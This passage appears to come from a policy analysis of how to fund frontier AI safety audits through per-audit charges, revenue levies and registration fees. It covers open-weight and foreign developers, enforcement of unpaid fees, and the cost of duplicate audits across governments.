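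The per-audit charge could do the most harm to safety, because developers would pay the least by avoiding audits. A developer could describe a new model as a minor update or keep it for internal use. The FRONTIER Act would partly address both tactics by having officials write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial and by covering internal use in the six-monthly assessments. Under the two-part fee, each avoided audit still saves the developer $569,000, so the supervisor rather than the developer should decide which models need an audit.

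### Open-weight and foreign developers

A company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, even if the model needs as much testing as a commercial one. If fees were based on revenue, other developers would pay for most of that testing. Other companies may earn money by running the model, but charging them would be awkward because they didn't train it and can't answer an auditor's questions. Charging the developer for each audit before release would be fairer if the developer can afford it.

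A yearly fee for each model on the market, like the FDA's programme fee, wouldn't suit open-weight models. A drug company can stop selling a drug, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the developer would owe the fee forever unless the regime picked an arbitrary end date.

A foreign developer may refuse to pay a levy, just as a foreign company may refuse to pay a fine. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* explains that recovering money is fairly simple when a company has assets in the UK, but that some providers have deliberately set themselves up in places where the company register reveals little. Oliver Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's work on online safety, suggested in *Online Safety Act* that Parliament let the regulator seek to have a site blocked for an unpaid fine alone, which it can't do now.

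The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model until it had registered and paid a fee, which gives it a stronger reason to pay than an invoice would. The fee could cover only the cost of registration, not the cost of licensing auditors. The penalty for not paying would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If Congress used the same penalty to enforce the levy in the example, a developer that owed $13 million would save money by not paying, unless the government stopped its models from operating.

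These measures would put little pressure on a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no local customers or assets, so taxpayers would probably have to pay for testing its models. Testing one release for four risks would cost about $2.3 million. The auditor wouldn't need permission, since anyone can download the weights, but nobody could test the model before publication unless the developer cooperated.

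### Duplicate audits

Several governments may want to audit the same developer. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three US states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a proposal for federal legislation. At the budget's rate, an organisational audit costs about $900,000. If each of the three states required its own audit, the total for six developers would rise from $5.5 million to $16.4 million, and most of the increase would pay for asking the same people the same questions again.

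Duplicate model tests would cost far more. A second government that repeated all 96 would add $54.6 million a year. The EU's Code of Practice, Kahn reports, asks developers to give outside evaluators free model access. If the second government did the same, developers would also have to supply more computing power without payment. If a levy includes compute, a developer that already supplies it in kind should be able to deduct that cost so that it doesn't pay twice.

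Some duplication is worth paying for, because a supervisor has to buy repeat audits anyway. Two governments could agree to accept most of each other's audits and each repeat a different fifth of them. Each would spend about $10.8 million on 19 repeats, and auditors wouldn't know which government might check their work. The agreement would have to let the two supervisors exchange confidential evidence. Neither government is likely to accept audits from a firm that the developer chose.

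Governments that share audits should coordinate their fees. If three of them each charged 0.05% of worldwide revenue, F would pay $600,000 in total, but A would pay $105 million, more than the whole mature budget. Each government could instead charge for its own supervisor and repeat audits, and split the cost of shared audits with the others. Ofcom's £10 million exemption would also help, because it would stop a country where a developer has few customers from claiming a share of that developer's worldwide revenue.
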